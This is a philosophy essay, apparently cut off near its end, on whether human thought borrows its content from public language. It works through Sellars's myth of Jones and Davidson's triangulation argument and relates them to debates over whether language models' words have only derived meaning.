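# Does human thought borrow its content from public language and social practice?

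## Borrowed content, in people and in language models

Three American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), Donald Davidson (1917–2003) and Robert Brandom (born 1950), each argued that a person's thoughts have their content only because of that person's relations to other speakers. They were arguing against the older and still common view that people have thoughts first and then use language to communicate them. For most of its history the dispute was mainly about humans and occasionally about animals, but it now also bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many philosophers hold that a language model's sentences mean something only because people gave the words their meaning. If people's thoughts also depend on other speakers for their content, then perhaps people borrow that content too.

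### Original and derived content

In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has no special connection with intending to do something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of the belief that the weather is rainy today, which is about today's weather. The content of a thought or sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being, and a thought or sentence can be true or false because of its content. Thoughts about the same object can differ in content. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that someone can hope Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. The object doesn't have to exist either, since people have believed in Poseidon.

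A road sign at a fork might have an arrow to the left and the words "Harbour 3 km". Its content is that the harbour is three kilometres down the left-hand road, and if engineers have since moved the road, the sign is wrong. The sign has this content only because people who could already think about harbours and distances put it up and agreed on how to read it. If the highway authority had chosen the opposite code for arrows, the same sign would direct drivers to the right. Philosophers call this derived content, meaning content that a thing has only because something else that already has content gives it.

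Suppose a fisherman drives to the harbour every morning and believes that it is three kilometres down the left-hand road. His belief has the same content as the sign. Yet nobody, it seems, decided what his brain state should be about, and nobody has to read it for it to be about the harbour. Content is original when it does not come from people's decisions and readings, as the sign's does. Derived content has a different source but is still real, since drivers who trust the sign reach the harbour.

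The sign is an easy case because it does nothing. Dennett and Haugeland also consider a soft-drink dispenser that accepts American quarters and rejects other objects. Suppose its owners ship it to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which a standard machine cannot tell from quarters if they were minted between 1966 and 1984. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and the same coins still put it in the same "accept" state, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. What counts as a mistake has changed with the purposes of the people who use the machine, which suggests that its state was about quarters only because its original users wanted a quarter-detector.

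Haugeland's own example, a computer that stores an encyclopedia and lets people type in questions, comes closer to a chatbot. Naive users might think they were talking to someone, but the answers would still get their meaning from the people who wrote and used the encyclopedia. Many have concluded from cases like these that no artefact could ever have original content. Dennett and Haugeland call this a "persuasive theme" but add that it "is not really an argument".

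Philosophers also disagree about whether anything has original content. Dennett came to attack the idea as a myth. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) identifies four claims in his attack: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that no distinction exists between the two, and that there is no such thing as original intentionality. The paper argues that Dennett establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. The second and third claims also conflict, because people cannot have only the derived kind if the two kinds are not distinct. Anyone who concludes that human thought borrows its content has to decide which of these claims they mean.

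### Norms and habits

The vending machine shows that content involves a difference between getting things right and getting them wrong. A norm of correctness is a standard by which a use of a word or a belief counts as right or wrong whatever people in fact do, while a habit is just what they do. If most drivers do 60 on a road with a limit of 50, the habit is 60 and the norm is 50, and someone who knew only the drivers' speeds could not work out the limit. Similarly, a toddler who calls every four-legged animal "dog" has a regular habit, but she is wrong about the cat. A record of her past usage would not reveal the mistake, because it would show her using "dog" for cats too.

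A theory of content has to make room for error of this kind. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog. Flies trigger a certain state in its nervous system, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state were about whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee" and the frog could never be mistaken. One proposal is that the bee is the wrong cause because a history of selection, by evolution or by learning, has given the state the job of detecting flies. For the vending machine, its owners' purposes determine what counts as an error.

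On the simplest social account, the toddler is wrong because her use of "dog" differs from her community's. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* adopts Haugeland's objection that if the community's usage sets the standard, it is hard to see how the whole community could be wrong. People once agreed that whales were fish, and their agreement did not make it true. Sellars, Davidson and Brandom all need a better standard than majority usage for their social accounts.

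Philosophers also disagree about the sense in which meaning is normative. Nearly everyone grants that "dog" applies correctly to dogs and incorrectly to cats. Some make a stronger claim, which *The Normativity of Meaning* explains, that meaning is tied to how people ought to act as well as to how they do act. A central issue is whether the stronger claim follows from the weaker one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* reports little consensus on whether the stronger claim is true. The dispute matters for machines because a machine's output might be correct or incorrect even if the machine isn't the kind of thing that ought to do anything.

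### How a language model comes by its words

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units whose connections change in strength during training. Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In the first, developers run the network over text from websites, books, articles and other sources, often trillions of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and its connections are adjusted to make the one the writer used more probable. The network can then continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In the second stage, developers train it on example questions with suitable answers, and then on answers that people have ranked, so that it favours the kind people preferred. When someone types a question, the model picks a likely next word,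 adds it to the text and repeats. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this history that a trained model only predicts words, a mistake they call the "redescription fallacy".

Theorists dispute what this history implies about meaning. Some, among them the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argue that a system trained this way cannot produce meaningful language, because nothing in its training connects words with the world. Others grant that the output has meaning and trace it to the people who wrote the text. Millière and Buckner cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who compare models to cultural technologies whose output is "derivatively meaningful". They also cite Emma Borg, who holds that a model's words have content through deference to the linguistic community, that is, by having the meaning that others give them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*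 (2025) calls a model's apparent grasp of meaning "an inheritance from the human authors" of its training text. Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise an unresolved problem for the inheritance view. Models seem able to coin names for things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture built out of typed characters, and nobody has used those names before.

### The parity argument and the participation reply

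Put the inheritance view of models next to the social accounts of human thought and an uncomfortable argument follows. The parity argument runs:

1. A model's words have content only because a community of speakers uses those words.
2. On the social accounts, a person's thoughts also have content only because of other speakers.
3. So if dependence on other speakers makes the model's content derived, it makes the content of human thought derived as well.

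The conclusion is a conditional, and people can use it in opposite directions. Someone who is sure that a model's content is derived may conclude that human thought is borrowed too. If they are instead sure that human thought is not borrowed, they will conclude that depending on a community cannot be what makes content derived, so either the model's content is original or something else makes it derived. A philosopher who thinks that thought comes before language will reject the second step, and can still hold that the model's content is derived, like the road sign's, while the fisherman's is original, like his own.

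The participation reply accepts that both people and models depend on a community and denies that they depend on it in the same way:

1. Words and thoughts get their content from a social practice, a shared activity whose participants treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect.
2. People take part in that practice. They make claims, answer for them and correct other people's.
3. A model takes no part in it and only copies its products.
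4. So the model's content is derived, while a person's thoughts have content as moves in a practice that she helps to keep going.

Versions of this reply predate ChatGPT. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) states the idea in its title and quotes Sellars's remark that to credit someone with knowledge is to place them "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Fenoglio (2026) develops the idea more fully in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that when a person and a model exchange messages, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for the results, and the model's output has whatever standing people give it. He holds that better models would not change this, because the test is "not behavioral but positional". On his view, to make a commitment is to occupy a place in a practice where others can challenge one's claims,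 impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlement to make those claims. No benchmark score shows that a system occupies such a place. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that place.

Because the test is positional, the reply does not have to be revised each time models become more capable. But its defenders have to explain what changes when a child becomes a participant in the practice of giving reasons. Infants do not start out as participants, and adults correct them and treat them as answerable well before they are.

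*A Categorical Analysis* similarly distinguishes taking part in norms from being useful to people who take part in them, and lists experience, intentionality and accountability as requirements for taking part. Requiring intentionality is awkward for anyone who uses participation to explain why human content is original. If a creature must already have intentionality to take part, taking part cannot be the source of its intentionality.

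### What would decide between them

The parity argument and the participation reply differ on four questions. One is whether dependence on others makes content derived at all. The road sign depends on people who had their thoughts before they made it. A citizen's vote also depends on other people, who must keep up the institution of voting for it to count, but it would be odd to say that she has borrowed it from them. The parity argument holds only if thought is like the sign, and the participation reply holds only if thought is more like the vote.

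It also matters whether training teaches a model norms or only regularities. *A Categorical Analysis* reports the philosopher Gubelmann's view that the second stage of training, in which human judgments shape the output, brings models into some norm-governed practices. It replies that a reward signal resembles giving reasons only on the surface. Another question is whether people can hold a model accountable for its assertions, so that it owes a defence or a retraction when someone objects. *If God Looked Into AIs* connects the two questions, arguing that models can get the training that rule-following needs only to the extent that they are answerable for what they produce. The last question is whether a model shares a world with the people it talks to. Two fishermen who disagree about the harbour can go there and look, but a model trained only on text has only other people's sentences about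 it. Whether those sentences give it enough contact with the world depends on what one thinks such contact is for.

Sellars, Davidson and Brandom disagree about what a thinker needs from others, so their answers will differ. Sellars requires training in a community's language. In a passage that Brandom excerpts, Sellars writes that children learn the noise "blue" much as a dog learns the noise "bone", and that "we leave the dog behind" when the noise comes to work within a system of rules. The child need not be trying to follow a rule during the early training. Sellars called the result pattern-governed behaviour. According to a passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because reinforcement has favoured it, not because those performing it intend the pattern.

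Davidson holds that a thinker must be able to interpret another speaker who can interpret her in turn, but the two need not share conventions or even a language. This differs from Sellars's view that a noise becomes a word only through its role in a system of rules. The second step of the parity argument is stated in terms of "other speakers" rather than a community because, for Davidson, one other speaker may be enough.

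Brandom requires participants to assess one another, each keeping track of what the others have committed themselves to and are entitled to claim. Fenoglio builds his positional test on this account, so an argument that models fail the test does not by itself show that they fail Sellars's or Davidson's requirements. Sellars's requirement concerns how a model learned its words, and Davidson's concerns whether the model and its user can interpret each other as responding to the same things. Davidson thought two speakers could do without a command of common usage, which a text-trained model has in abundance.

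## Sellars: thought understood on the model of public speech

Sellars kept much of the older view that thought comes before language. He agreed that thoughts occur inside people, that many are never spoken, and that when someone says what she thinks, the thought causes the words. But he denied that people learn what a thought is by looking inward, and that explaining what speech means requires appealing to thoughts.

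Sellars argued for this view mainly in three essays. *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) describes how people who began with speech alone could have come by the idea of a thought. This raises the question of how speech can mean anything before anyone has the idea of a thought behind it. Sellars had worked on that question in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), which he expanded in 1963 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, and he returned to it in *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969).

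### The story of Jones

Sellars argued that we cannot first learn what thoughts are by looking inward, because a person can notice a kind of thing only if she already has the concept of that kind. He applied this even to colours. He held that a child acquires the concept of red over a long period, as the people around her reinforce her responses to public objects, rather than starting out aware of red and then learning its name.

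Rosenthal (2025), in *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, makes a similar argument about thinking. Someone who is aware of thinking that it is raining is aware of her state as a thought about rain. That awareness already uses the concept of a thought, so it does not explain where she got the concept. Rosenthal considers the answer that the concept is innate but sets it aside for lack of independent support.

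Sellars's own answer is a story, which he called a piece of anthropological science fiction. In it, prehistoric people speak a language that describes only public things. Sellars calls the language Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who had argued that talk about minds is largely talk about how people behave and would behave. It has words for "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", and it has conditionals, so the Ryleans can say that a man would run if he saw a bear. But they cannot say that he is thinking about bears, because they have no notion of anything going on inside him that is about bears.

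Next, Sellars gives the Ryleans the means to talk about what words mean. They can now say that "rot" means red, or that a neighbour's statement was false. He insists that such remarks are not shorthand for remarks about causes and effects. An English speaker who says that "Es regnet" means it is raining implies that Germans use the sentence in much the same circumstances as she uses "It is raining", but she is also saying something more. At this stage the Ryleans can describe utterances, but only utterances, as being about something.

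Then a genius called Jones appears. Triplett and deVries explain in *Is Sellars's Rylean Hypothesis Plausible?* that he is puzzled because people often talk their way through a task, and their talk makes sense of what they do, but they also behave intelligently without speaking. Suppose a hunter silently turns back at the edge of a frozen lake. Jones proposes that something happened inside the hunter that was like his saying "The ice is too thin", and that speech in general is the last stage of a process that begins with such inner episodes.

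Jones explains conduct by supposing that there are episodes nobody can hear, just as a physicist explains the pressure and temperature of a gas by supposing that it consists of molecules nobody can see. He models these episodes on speech, but only some features of speech carry over. On Rosenthal's account, if a speaker asserts that it is raining, Jones supposes an inner state that also has the character of an assertion and the content that it is raining, but makes no sound. Rosenthal thinks the inner state need not have the grammar of a sentence either, since people can often express one thought equally well in sentences of different structure. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that thoughts have sentence-like parts. Other inner states correspond to wishes rather than assertions. One such state can cause both a person's action and her remark about what she is doing, which explains why people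 can usually say what they are doing.

At this stage people apply the theory to themselves just as they apply it to others. If Dick picks up an umbrella and looks at the sky, Tom can conclude that Dick is thinking it will rain, and Dick can reach the same conclusion about himself on the same evidence. Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that it will rain" and his behaviour supports this, and frowning when it doesn't. In time Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without first observing his behaviour, so the theory's words now also serve for reporting. Rosenthal compares genes, which biologists first posited to explain heredity and later found ways to observe.

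So direct access to one's own thoughts, which makes introspection look like the source of the concept of thought, comes last in Sellars's story. He did not deny that people have this access, but he held that it is neither complete nor infallible. He also asked in passing whether Dick's training had to succeed at all. Rosenthal takes this to leave open that people could have had thoughts without ever coming to know them directly.

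It is unclear whether Sellars meant the story as history. Tripodi, in *Revisiting the Myth of Jones*, restates it as a conditional: if people who could talk about meaning, but had no concept of an inner mental event, learned the theory and received the right training, they would acquire the concept of a thought. That could be true even if no such people ever lived. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* likewise requires only that the story be a coherent alternative to the view that people are born with their concepts of mind or get them from introspection. Rosenthal reads Sellars as making the stronger claim that early humans did gradually arrive at the concept by explaining one another's behaviour. The weaker reading is enough for the argument against the introspective view, which owes much of its appeal to the apparent lack of any other explanation. The historical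 claim needs evidence about early humans or young children, which a story cannot provide.

### Three kinds of move

The Ryleans' speech means something before Jones arrives, and Sellars cannot explain this by their thoughts without giving up his claim that thought is understood on the model of speech. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* he compares speaking a language with playing chess. A piece of wood is a bishop because of how players may move it, and a sound is the word "red" because of the moves speakers make to and from it.

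A driver who sees a traffic light and says "That light is red" makes what Sellars calls a language-entry transition, from seeing something to a sentence. She can then go on to "That light is coloured", to "That light is not green" and, given what she knows about traffic, to "I shall stop now". These are intra-linguistic moves, from words to words. When she brakes, the step from "I shall stop now" to stopping is a language-departure transition. Sellars reserves the term "move" for the intra-linguistic steps because a move, as in chess, goes from one position in the game to another, and neither seeing the light nor braking is a position in language.

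A sensor that plays a recording of "red" whenever red light strikes it makes only the first step, so on this account it does not say that anything is red. Someone who had learned from books that red things are coloured and not green, but could not pick out a red thing, would have the steps between words but not the step from seeing. Using the word with its full meaning requires all three kinds of step.

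This gives Sellars a way to explain "'Rot' means red" without mentioning thoughts. An English speaker learns from the statement that "rot" plays roughly the same role in German as "red" does in English. A Rylean could establish this by observing what Germans say when they look at tomatoes, what they go on to say, and what they do.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never clearly explains the moves and transitions on which his account depends. In the driver's case, the step from "red" to "coloured" seems to be part of the meaning of "red". The step to "I shall stop now" seems to come from traffic law, since someone from a country without traffic lights could understand "red" without taking that step. Sellars needs a principle for choosing which steps contribute to meaning, unless he accepts that they all do and that any two people with different beliefs therefore mean different things by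 their words.

Sellars also thought that the steps have to be correct, not just the ones people usually take. Rosenthal doubts this. He suggests that the rules of speech may summarize very complicated dispositions, which one could in principle describe without the word "ought". He also points out that the story of Jones works either way, because it needs only an account of what speech means that makes no appeal to thoughts. He is right about Jones, but on an account in terms of dispositions alone, the toddler who calls cats "dog" is not making a mistake.

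### The regress of rules

If speaking correctly means following rules, learning to speak looks impossible. *Some Reflections on Language Games* opens with the problem:

1. Learning a language is learning to obey its rules.
2. To obey a rule, a person must understand what the rule requires.
3. A rule for the word "red" is a sentence about the word "red", so understanding the rule takes a language in which one can talk about words.
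4. The learner must have learned that language too, by learning to obey its rules, and those rules belong to a further language, and so on without end.

For Sellars, someone follows a rule only if her knowing or believing that the circumstances are of a certain kind helps to bring about what she does. He doesn't think we can escape by saying that a learner obeys a rule whenever her behaviour fits it, because far too many things would then count as rule-followers, including thunder, which regularly comes after lightning.

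His own solution is pattern-governed behaviour, which he illustrates with the dance of honeybees. A returning bee turns and waggles in a way that tells the hive where the food is. The bee does not have the dance in mind, but each turn still occurs because of its place in the pattern, since bees whose nervous systems produced the dance did better and passed those nervous systems on.

Training by adults does for children what natural selection does for bees. Adults encourage a child who says "red" to red things and, according to the definition Waggish quotes, extinguish her tendency to say it in the wrong places. The resulting pattern is the adults' standard, and it explains what she says even though she has no idea of a standard. Sellars still gave rules a part in speaking, since a mature speaker can state them, follow them and criticise her own speech by them. To stop the regress, only the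 beginning of the process has to do without rule-following.

Sellars uses a similar device for knowledge. In his view, a person who reports that something is green expresses knowledge only if she also knows that such reports are reliable signs of green things. Knowing this seems to require earlier observations, which would require earlier knowledge, and so on. Sellars replies that she must now be able to cite past occasions on which her reports were accurate, but she need not have known at the time that they were. Her early utterances were trained responses that only looked like reports.

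On Sellars's account, each generation learns from an earlier one that already has the rules. This explains how speakers pass on a language, but not how the first speakers came to have one. The example of the bees shows that natural selection can produce a pattern without a trainer, but not how a pattern of noises became a practice in which some uses were wrong.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

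The adults in this account apply a standard to a child who does not understand it. Sellars explains how that is possible in *Language as Thought and as Communication*, developing his 1956 remark that "not all ought is ought to do". An ought-to-do requires a person to perform a certain action in certain circumstances. It applies only to someone who can recognise the circumstances and has some idea of the action. An ought-to-be requires things of some kind to be in a certain state whenever some condition holds, and the things need not understand anything. For example, a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, and one that strikes at twenty past has gone wrong, although it has no concept of an hour. People come under such rules too. They ought to feel sympathy for the bereaved, although feeling sympathy is not an action they can simply decide to perform.

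An ought-to-be usually implies that somebody ought to do something. If a clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, its maker ought to build it to do so, and its owner ought to have it repaired when it fails.

Sellars applies the distinction between ought-to-be and ought-to-do to words. People ought to respond to red objects in sunlight by saying, or being ready to say, "This is red". A small child, like a clock, is subject to this kind of rule as an ought-to-be. The rule gives her parents an ought-to-do, which is to train her to respond this way. The parents need the concepts of red and of saying something, and some grasp of the rule. The child, as trainee, needs only the ability to respond differently to different colours and to change with encouragement. Laboratory rats could be trainees in this sense, and whether a language model is one depends on what its training shares with the child's.

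The child differs from the clock because she can go from trainee to trainer. As her responses become connected to moves between words and to actions, she comes to understand the rules that others once applied to her. She can then correct her little brother and herself. Sellars regards the whole linguistic community, whose members began as trainees and became trainers, as the smallest unit in which we can make sense of conceptual thinking.

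Ought-to-bes still govern adults. A driver does not decide to see that the light is red, and usually does not decide to conclude that it is not green. These responses can be correct or incorrect, but she does not make them on purpose. Sellars thinks much candid speech is like this, and calls it thinking out loud. Informing or persuading somebody is an action, and he treats it as a further use of an ability that people exercise first in thinking out loud. So the public speech he starts from is thinking out loud, not communication.

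### Chisholm's objection

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that Sellars had the order backwards. Chisholm, in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952), had taken up Franz Brentano's thesis that only mental phenomena are about anything and that nothing physical shows any feature like it. In 1956 he and Sellars began to exchange letters, which appeared in print in 1958. Chisholm argued as follows:

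1. Thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, though they would be cruder.
2. Language would be about nothing if there were no thoughts. If there were no people, and the mark "Hund" somehow came into existence, it would not mean dog.
3. So thoughts are the source of all aboutness, and language has only what it gets from them.

On this view, language gets its meaning from thought, as a road sign gets its meaning from the people who put it up. Tsuchiya notes in *Meaning and Intentionality* that both men reject the behaviourist attempt to translate talk about thinking into talk about behaviour, so their disagreement lies elsewhere.

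Sellars replied that thoughts come before speech in the order of causes, since they bring about speech and can occur without it. But he held that speech comes first in the order of understanding, because people grasp what it is for a thought to be about something by extending what they already understand about words. Rosenthal traces this distinction to Aristotle and illustrates it with physics. Physical objects consist of particles, but people knew about the objects first and learned about particles by explaining how objects behave.

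Chisholm, unsatisfied, asked whether the people in the story, if they thought a little about their statements about meaning, wouldn't see that those statements entail something about speakers' thoughts. Rosenthal answers on Sellars's behalf that the entailment is obvious to us because we absorbed Jones's theory long ago. Jones defines thoughts as the states that speech expresses, so once people accept the theory, meaningful speech implies thought. This explains why Chisholm would find the entailment obvious even if Sellars were right, but it doesn't show that Sellars is right, because someone who thinks the entailment was there from the start would find it just as obvious.

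An account of meaning that the Ryleans could use without the idea of a thought would settle the matter, and Sellars's account in terms of moves is the candidate. Chisholm could still object that a word's role depends on what people say when they speak candidly, and that speaking candidly seems to mean saying what one thinks. Sellars can answer that spontaneous speech comes first, that lying and holding back are later skills, and that one can learn to recognise spontaneous speech without a theory of what lies behind it. That is plausible for small children. But his reply to Chisholm is then only as strong as his account of the moves, which is the part that Gauker finds unclear.

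John Searle later took a stronger position than Chisholm. Rosenthal reports that Searle accepted language as a useful device for explaining the aboutness of thought, but held that the real analysis must explain the aboutness of language through that of thought, because meaning something by one's words can't exist independently, as believing can. Sellars can accept this dependence but reject Searle's conclusion, because one thing can depend on another for its existence without our having to understand it through the other.

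Sellars has therefore partly answered the third step of Chisholm's argument. Even if speech depends on thoughts for its existence, it does not follow that the meaning of speech is a copy of the meaning of thoughts, or that philosophers must explain the first by the second. He can largely accept the second step as a claim about causes. The story of Jones does not answer the first step, that there would be thoughts about things without language.

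### Thought itself, or only our concept of it

The Ryleans already think before Jones proposes his theory, which would be false if they did not. They turn back from thin ice and work things out in silence. The story therefore makes our concept of thought depend on speech, without making thought depend on having that concept. Similarly, electricians understand current partly on the model of flowing water, though electricity does not depend on water. The story also does not show that only speakers think, since everyone in it can speak from the beginning.

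In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, McDowell grants that people understand inner episodes on the model of speech, but points out that we might still apply the resulting concepts to animals that have no speech. An animal that flees a predator does what makes sense given what it has seen. McDowell nevertheless thinks that language makes a difference of kind. On his view, animals respond to things that are in fact reasons, but only speakers respond to them as reasons. A person who feels inclined to run can ask whether the danger is a good reason to run, and then decide. To do that she has to consider the danger without simply reacting to it, and she can do so because she can say how things are.

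Sellars has a separate thesis, psychological nominalism, that does apply to thought itself. It holds that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". On this view, a child who has not yet learned a language is not aware of the facts that her words will later label. McDowell adds that Sellars's logical space of reasons includes more than knowledge, and that someone merely thinking of a celestial city also has a place in it. If that is right, training in a public language is part of what makes conceptual thought possible, and Chisholm's first step is false for such thought.

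The argument for the thesis is less convincing than the thesis itself. It assumes that noticing a kind of thing requires the concept of that kind, and that children acquire concepts by being trained to use words. Someone who thinks that infants or animals can sort things into kinds, and make mistakes about them, without such training will accept neither assumption. Chisholm concedes that thought without language would be cruder, but he can still say that it has content, because a crude thought about a bear is still about a bear. Sellars later allowed that animals represent their surroundings in some way.

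Even if Sellars is right about training, it does not follow that a speaker's thoughts have derived content, as the road sign has. The fisherman's belief that the harbour light is red has its content because of how it connects with what he sees, what he concludes and how he steers. His parents helped to establish those connections, but the connections are his own in the sense that, unlike the sign's meaning, they do not depend on a reader.

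The standard that makes the fisherman's belief correct or incorrect is less clearly his own. It applied before he understood it, and Sellars holds that it exists only as part of a practice that other people maintain. So Sellars's account of training, not his myth of Jones, supports the parity argument's second step, that a person's thoughts have content only because of other speakers. On that account, the fisherman depends on his community for the difference between using "red" correctly and incorrectly, and would still do so even if he never spoke to anyone again.

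## Davidson: thought requires interpreting another speaker

Sellars held that thought depends on a community that trains children in its rules. Davidson also held that nobody could think without other people, but he required only one other speaker, whose speech the thinker must be able to interpret. He argued for this in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982), and in later essays he tried to explain what the other speaker contributes.

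### The dog at the oak

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story meant to show that dogs think, and Davidson retells it in *Rational Animals*. A dog chases the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, runs on to the oak, rears up and paws at the trunk. Nearly anyone watching would explain the dog's behaviour by saying that it thinks the cat is up the oak.

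Davidson asks exactly which thought the dog has. Even if the oak is also the oldest tree in the garden, a person can believe that the cat is in the oak without believing that it is in the oldest tree, and we can find out by asking her. Nothing the dog does distinguishes the two beliefs. In Couto's (2022) version, a dog wags its tail because its owner, the President of the United States, is home. It is hard to say whether the dog believes that the President is home.

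Davidson argues that a belief is about a tree only if it belongs with many other beliefs about trees, for instance that they have leaves and roots and do not fly. There is no fixed list, but if a creature has none of these beliefs, we have no reason to say that it is thinking about a tree. He thinks that without speech we cannot tell whether the dog has enough of them, so we cannot tell whether it has a belief about that tree, even one under no particular description.

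Neither point shows that the dog has no thoughts. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, responds with Davidson's own comparison between reporting thoughts and measuring temperature. The same afternoon is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 Fahrenheit, and both readings are equally correct. There may likewise be several equally good ways to put a dog's simpler thoughts into our words. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, points out that even if thoughts and sentences both draw fine distinctions, thought requires language only if nothing else can draw them. Davidson conceded in 1982 that the considerations he had given so far suggested only that there "probably can't be much thought without language". He needed another argument to show that there can't be any.

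### From belief to language

The argument that Davidson gives in the two essays runs:

1. A creature that has any thoughts, including wishes and intentions, has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief is to understand that a belief can be mistaken, so that how someone takes things to be is one matter and how they are is another.
4. The contrast between true and mistaken belief arises only in interpreting another's speech.
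5. So only a creature that interprets the speech of others has beliefs, or any thoughts at all.

Few people dispute that other kinds of thought need beliefs. Someone who wants money, for example, usually wants it because she believes it will buy things. Much more surprising is the claim that believers need the concept of belief, which Davidson (2004) defends in *Problems of Rationality*. He imagines an engineer who designs a robot to survive in hostile country, with sensors, defences and the ability to learn. The robot can go wrong, but only by the standard of its designer's purpose, just as the drinks machine in Panama went wrong only by its owners' standard. He says an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, because the poison simply set off its eating.

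Davidson asks what it takes to recognise one's own mistake. Someone who believes there is a dragon in the closet opens the door, sees no dragon, is surprised, and recognises that her belief was false. A dog barking up one tree after a cat will run to the maple if the cat appears there, but it is not clear whether the dog has discovered that it was wrong or has just switched from one behaviour to another.

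Davidson and Sellars both think that a trained response is not yet a thought, but they differ over what training can achieve. Sellars looked to the system of moves that the response joins, while Davidson put more weight on the idea of a mistake, which he thought correction alone could not supply. In a 1997 passage that Couto quotes, Davidson compares toilet training a dog or a child to adjusting a bathtub so that it stops spilling over. The training changes what the child does without teaching her that what she did before was incorrect.

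The obvious objection is that a creature can be wrong without understanding that it can be wrong. Davidson reasonably says that before we credit a creature with the belief that the sun is shining, we should want evidence that it could believe this falsely. But his argument also requires the creature to know that beliefs can be false.

Roskies supports the objection with the example of young children. A child of two or three may say "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone would deny that she has beliefs. Psychologists often test for the concept of belief by checking whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief, and by the classic tests most children lack the concept until about four. Some researchers, using other tests, find it in infants who do not yet speak. Davidson's argument fails either way, because children have beliefs before the concept of belief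 if the classic tests are right, and have the concept before language if the infant tests are right.

Davidson probably had a less demanding concept in mind, since he speaks of an awareness, "no matter how inarticulately held", that what one thinks may be false. A two-year-old could have that awareness. But the less the concept requires, the harder it is to see why only speakers could have it.

### Why a speaker needs the idea of a mistake

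Interpreters of speech certainly have a use for the idea of a mistake. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, uses the example of someone who says "rabbit" on seeing what her companion recognises as a hedgehog. The companion could decide that by "rabbit" she means hedgehogs as well. But he has often taken the word to mean rabbits, and they have understood each other. She also cannot see the animal's head from where she is standing. He makes better sense of her by supposing that she is wrong about the animal.

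Interpreters face this choice all the time, because what a person says depends both on what her words mean and on what she believes. Davidson advises assuming that she is mostly right about her surroundings and mostly rational. Sometimes these assumptions conflict, and the interpreter does best to accept that she has made a mistake. Anyone who interprets for long must therefore distinguish what the speaker believes from what is true.

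Davidson needs the further claim that nothing else could give a creature this distinction. In 1982 he supports it with an analogy from surveying. A surveyor finds the distance of a church tower by sighting it from both ends of a line of known length and calculating the rest of the triangle. Someone bolted to the ground, Davidson says, would know only the tower's direction, and could give no content to the question of how far away it was. He compares two creatures responding to the same object to the two sighting points, and the language between them to the measured line. Having two viewpoints on one object gives each creature the idea of how the object is, apart from how anyone takes it to be. Ludwig distinguishes two uses of triangulation in Davidson's work, one of which is to explain how a creature gets the concept of objective truth.

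Davidson acknowledged that his analogy was not a proof. To complete the argument, he would have to show that sharing a truth with others is the only way to arrive at the contrast between belief and truth. "I confess I do not know how to show this", he wrote, adding that he had no idea how else anyone could do so.

Ludwig proposes another way. A walker thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer, he sees a small withered tree in the same place. He also believes that men do not turn into trees, so he has to give up one of these beliefs, and the easiest to give up is that he saw a man. One person at two times therefore has two viewpoints on one world. This fits the surveying analogy better than Davidson's own use of it, because a surveyor can do the job alone by walking from one end of the line to the other.

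Davidson could reply with his argument that surprise cannot be the source of the concept of objective truth, since nobody can be surprised in his sense without already having the concept. He could say the same of the walker, who might simply replace one belief with another and never think of the earlier one as false. But the companion who decides that the speaker is wrong about the hedgehog must also already have the idea of a mistake. The walker has as much use for that idea as the interpreter does, and neither example explains where the idea first comes from.

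Malcolm's dog raises a further difficulty. Someone watching it bark at the oak sees that it is mistaken, without sharing a language with it. Davidson could reply that the dog has no beliefs and so can't be mistaken, but Ludwig objects that this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

Ludwig points out that even if Davidson is right that only speech gives a creature a use for the idea of a mistake, it doesn't follow that a thinker must have talked to anybody. To have a concept is to be able to apply it when the occasion comes, and someone might be able to interpret a speaker without ever having met one. The argument would then show that thinkers must have a language, but not that they depend on other people. The second step of the parity argument requires that dependence, since it says that a person's thoughts have content only because of other speakers.

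### How much Davidson denied

According to Couto, Davidson claims only that we could never confirm that creatures without language have thoughts. She thinks most readers misunderstand him as claiming that such creatures have none. On her reading, we are justified in saying that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak because saying so is useful. Its usefulness does not show that the statement is literally true, since people can also explain thermostats and heat-seeking missiles by attributing thoughts to them.

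Some of Davidson's remarks support her. In 1975 he called what he had outlined "not an argument, but a proposal", which nobody need accept. In 1987 he said that we need not credit monkeys with beliefs to explain why they cry out at danger, but added that he was not arguing that they have no beliefs.

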